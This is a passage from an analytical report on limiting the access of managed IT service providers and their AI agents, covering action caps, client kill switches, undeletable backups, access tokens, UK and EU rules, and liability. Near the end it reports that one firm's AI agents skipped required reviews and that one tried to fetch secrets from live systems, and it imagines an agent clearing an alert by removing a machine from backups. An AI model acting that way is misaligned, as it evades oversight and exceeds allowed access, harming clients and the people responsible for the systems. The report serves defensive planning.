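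A cap on the number of machines an account can reach in an hour is simpler. At 20 machines an hour, the provider with 1,000 machines would need 50 hours to reach them all, compared with about ten minutes at Datto's default request limit. An intruder who started at 10 p.m. and was discovered at 8 a.m. would have reached 200 machines. As with CrowdStrike's staged release, the delay helps only if somebody looks at the results.

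The cap has to count machines over time, because a program using Datto's programming interface starts jobs one device at a time and would never exceed a per-order limit. It would also delay an urgent patch by two days, so providers would need a way to lift it, and attackers would look for that way too.

### A switch the client controls

A client can already cut off some of a provider's cloud access. Either the client or the provider can cancel Microsoft's older delegated rights, and the client can disable an application in its own tenant. On office computers, the only way to cut off access is often to remove the management agent or unplug the machine. A simple switch could make the agent reject new commands while leaving the computer usable.

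This would have helped most in Cloud Hopper. Ericsson's staff could see in September 2016 that intruders had come in through the connection to HPE, and they had time to act. A client of a provider hit through Kaseya had no warning before its files were encrypted. In October 2026 the main sweep of tenants came the day before ConnectWise's first advisory, so a client that responded to the advisory could only have prevented later sign-ins.

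A switch can also be misused. A caller posing as the provider could persuade a receptionist to turn off the tool that would have removed his malware. An office might also turn off updates on a busy morning and forget to turn them back on. An alert to both the provider and the client's owner would reduce that risk.

Disabling a provider's accounts when the contract ends takes a client almost no effort, but it is easy to overlook, so the Five Eyes agencies remind clients to do it.

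### Backups that the provider cannot delete

Many ransomware programs look for backups and encrypt or delete them. NCSC and its partners therefore recommend separate, isolated copies, and advise providers to encrypt offline backups with keys also kept offline. Some storage can also block all deletions for a set period, even by an administrator. With a 30-day period, an intruder who had all the provider's passwords could not destroy yesterday's copy.

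The N-central attackers reached a backup server at the victim Sophos described, which is why backup copies need protection from the provider's own access rights. In the October attack, the existing backups survived, but clients could not use them for at least nine days. A second copy held by an unrelated company would have given them a usable backup during that time.

Undeletable backups require extra storage. If a client has one terabyte of data and changes 2% of it a day, keeping 30 days of changes adds 0.6 terabytes. These copies can also preserve data that the client has a duty to erase, and they don't protect new data if backups stop running. If an AI agent clears an alert by dropping a computer from the backup schedule, the old copies stay safe but become less useful over time, so the client as well as the provider should receive the failure alerts.

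### A list of everything that can issue orders

The November attackers probably got in through an extension that many providers no longer needed. An inventory of extensions, applications and keys would have included it. For each item, the inventory should list its name, the clients it can reach, the commands it can issue, who is responsible for it and when it expires. Anything without a responsible person is a candidate for removal.

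The Five Eyes agencies give similar advice about accounts and systems, particularly those on the boundary between a provider and its customers. A provider with 50 clients might spend an afternoon every few months checking its own console. Checking all 50 of their tenants for old approvals, such as the forgotten SkyKick connections, takes longer.

An inventory wouldn't reveal that RMM+ accepted a blank key unless somebody tested the software, and it doesn't protect against an unknown flaw in a product the provider needs. It is still the cheapest of these limits, and a provider can start one without waiting for a software maker.

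### Limits on an AI agent's access

In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to use sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for AI agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Sandboxing means running a program in a closed environment where it can do little damage. It suits an agent that drafts scripts or sorts tickets, but one that repairs clients' computers has to act outside the sandbox, so its safety depends mostly on its access rights and on whoever checks its work.

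*Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), treats capability, access and intended authority as separate matters. The DFSA regulates firms in Dubai's financial centre, but it does not present the paper as regulatory guidance. If an AI agent is meant to repair a dental practice's computer but repairs a law office's instead, it has the capability and the access to do so, but not the intended authority.

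A provider could close most of that gap by giving the agent its own identity and a new token for every ticket, valid for one client and 30 minutes. Requesting a token for every ticket would frustrate technicians, but software can do it hundreds of times a day. The agent's actions would also appear in the logs under its own name. The system that issues the tokens would then need the strongest protection, because anyone who controlled it could create a token for any client.

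### When limits slow the defenders

Limits on providers' access can also hinder defenders, who use the same channels as attackers. On the evening of the Kaseya attack, Huntress placed its protective file on thousands of computers. A strict cap or a slow approval would have prevented this. Attacks are also getting faster. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) says that AI models help attackers turn a newly published patch into a working attack within hours, and that AI agents then test stolen credentials on many systems in parallel.

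The law firm also points out that hurried containment can cause harm, for example when a company revokes the credentials of a service its customers depend on. DTC's clients lost up to a day's work when a security product wrongly isolated 350 machines. So it would be a mistake to exempt defenders completely or to treat an order to isolate machines like any other order.

Limits should be looser for reversible actions than for permanent ones. For example, a technician could isolate 100 machines at once alone, but would need a colleague's approval to delete files or run a new script on them.

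If approval takes five minutes, an attack at the fastest pace seen in November reaches another 48 machines during the delay. The approval rule protects more machines than it exposes if, for every 20 attacks in which it delays the defenders, it prevents at least one misuse of the console that would have reached all 1,000 machines. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the true ratio, which surely differs between a provider with its own night shift and one with three employees.

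### European rules

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers managed service providers and managed security service providers, including MDR companies. It generally applies to medium-sized and large firms. They must manage their security risks, including those from their own suppliers. They must also report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Each member state puts the directive into its own law, so the details vary by country.

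Britain left the EU before NIS2, and the UK government acknowledges that its existing rules do not regulate the security of managed services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change that. It was introduced on 12 November 2025, and a number of its requirements will be phased in through secondary legislation (Arzuaga, *A New Cyber Order*, 2026). The House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November 2026, and the Lords planned to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). At the start of December, the Bill was therefore near the end of its passage but not yet law.

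The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would apply to companies that continuously manage customers' IT systems through a connection or other access to them, according to Mondaq's *United Kingdom Proposes Changes In The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. They would have to register with the Information Commissioner (the data protection regulator), take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and report serious incidents.

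ITPro's *How the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill could impact MSPs* reports that the Bill would cover providers with at least 50 employees and a turnover above €10 million, or about 1,100 firms. Solicitors Journal's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* cites a government estimate of 900 to 1,100. Frontier Economics counted 12,867 active firms, so the Bill would cover between 7% and 9% of them. The covered firms probably earn most of the industry's revenue, but a provider with a dozen employees and administrator rights in 50 organisations would normally be exempt. If the roughly 11,800 firms below the threshold had only ten clients each, they would have about 118,000 clients in total.

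The Bill offers a partial remedy by letting regulators designate "critical suppliers", meaning companies that directly supply an essential service or a regulated provider and whose failure could cause significant disruption. A small provider that runs a hospital's computers might qualify, as might a company such as Kaseya, N-able or ConnectWise, because regulated providers buy its software. Mondaq notes that NIS2 does not regulate critical suppliers directly, so the British rules could reach further up the supply chain.

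### What 24 hours and 72 hours would achieve

A regulated British provider would have 24 hours after becoming aware of an incident to send a basic notification, and 72 hours to send a full report. Business Quarter reports that the duty also covers significant breaches that have not yet disrupted anything, such as espionage. After the full report, the provider would have to identify the customers probably harmed and tell them what happened.

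Mondaq states that the United Kingdom does not require customer notification, which conflicts with Business Quarter's late-November account of the Bill and with Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, which also describes stricter customer reporting. The later account is more likely to reflect the amended text.

None of these deadlines would have stopped the fast attacks. The November intruder needed about 90 minutes, so a client told three days later could only have started cleaning up. The deadlines would have made a big difference in Cloud Hopper, because a legal duty to inform clients within days would have made it much harder for HPE's lawyers to tell staff to keep an investigation secret.

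Clients also have to believe the warning. Criminals sent fake Kaseya updates in 2021, and a genuine notice asking people to change their passwords looks much like a fake. In a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email software, 46% of British adults said they had questioned whether a message was genuine. A provider can agree on a telephone number with its clients beforehand, which is cheap and doesn't rely on email that the attackers may be reading.

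A provider that broke the rules would face penalties linked to its turnover, according to Pinsent Masons. The Bill as introduced set the maximum for the most serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider just above the size threshold, £17 million is more than a year's revenue, so regulators would presumably fine it far less. Fines may make providers more careful, but they don't compensate clients whose computers are down.

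### The American position

The United States seems to have no comparable federal law for managed service providers. American agencies helped write the 2022 advice, but they cannot punish a provider for reusing passwords across its clients. CISA's deadline for fixing N-central applied to federal agencies but not to the thousands of companies that use the product.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 calls for operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. It depends on detailed rules from CISA. A provider that looks after dentists and law offices would have little reason to think the act applied to it. Reports under the act also go to the government, and filing one does not by itself oblige a provider to warn its customers. Officials complained of this gap after Cloud Hopper.

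Most American clients therefore rely on the contract to set obligations that a statute would set in Europe. The Five Eyes agencies suggest that it specify who is responsible for each security task, how and when the provider reports an incident, and what the client can see of the provider's activity in its network. They also advise keeping important logs for at least six months, about as long as the 180 days that Datto keeps its activity log. A large company can insist on such terms, but a small client such as a dental practice usually signs the provider's standard contract.

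### Whether the rules reach an AI agent

NIS2 predates the AI agents that now work in providers' consoles, but its general duty to manage risk should still cover them. So should the British duty to secure the systems on which a managed service relies. A provider that gave an AI agent unlimited access to every client might have trouble defending that as appropriate and proportionate. Because these duties are general, though, each provider has to decide what they require, and that may become clear only after an accident.

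On 12 October 2026 the British government said it would explore strengthening the Bill against AI risks and look at how organisations could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment a week later to help it find out how AI security incidents happen.

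The resulting clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller, in *Cyber security*, argues that the clause is too narrow because "you can't lose oversight you never had". He works for HelmGuard, a company that monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules. He also reports that HelmGuard's own agents skipped required reviews and that one tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. The attempt failed, and reporting such a near miss would be voluntary under the Bill.

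Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, instead reads the amendment as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Both readings could be right, since a clause can give ministers wide powers to investigate and still be vague about which events trigger them.

The clause is hard to apply to a provider whose AI agent makes a mistake while staying within its permissions. If the agent applies the wrong repair to 300 machines after a technician approves the job with one click, the provider could argue that it never lost control, because a person had agreed to it. Either way, the clause concerns information after an incident and does not require a separate identity for the agent, a cap on its orders or a human check before it acts.

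### Who pays for the damage

A client normally claims first against its provider, because that is the company it has a contract with. The provider may then claim against the platform's maker. The client usually has no contract with that maker or with the company whose AI model chose the command.

Contracts often cap what each side can recover, commonly at the fees for a set period. The example below shows how such caps might work for the provider with 50 clients and 20 machines at each. It uses invented prices and sets both caps at one year's fees.

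| Contract | Price per machine per month | Machines | Most that the customer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client with provider | $150 | 20 | $36,000 |
| Provider with software maker | $3 | 1,000 | $36,000 |

A client that lost $100,000 in a week without computers would bear $64,000 of the loss itself. If all 50 clients claimed the maximum, the provider would owe $1.8 million, its entire revenue for the year, and could recover $36,000 of it, or $720 per client, from the software maker. Many small providers would go bankrupt before paying that much, so even a cap that looks generous for one client's loss offers little protection when every client is hit at once.

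Insurance has the same weakness. A provider with $1 million of cover could pay each of the 50 clients $20,000. A client's own policy is a better safeguard, provided it covers failures at a supplier. Since 2023, however, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from some state-backed attacks. The exclusion is aimed at attacks that seriously impair a country. The theft from ConnectWise did not do that, but an insurer could still cite Microsoft's attribution of it to a group aligned with the Chinese state to dispute a claim.

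A Georgia court has begun to test how far a software maker can be liable for an accident. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta Air Lines to continue its lawsuit against CrowdStrike over the 2024 outage, including a claim of gross negligence, but did not decide whether CrowdStrike was at fault. Delta also argued that it had not agreed to automatic updates. A dental practice whose provider chose the software would be in a much weaker position than Delta, which was a direct customer with losses large enough to justify years of litigation.

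AI agents make these disputes harder. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can destroy or disclose information without any attacker, and that it is unclear whether this counts as a security incident, a defective product or an inherent limit of the technology. The classification may determine who pays. If an insurance policy covers only unauthorised access, the insurer could refuse a claim for files that an agent deleted using a valid token. The AI company could blame the provider for granting too much access, and the provider could point to the technician's approval. A client can settle some of these questions in advance with a clause that treats every action of the provider's AI agents as the provider's own, whether or not a person approved it.
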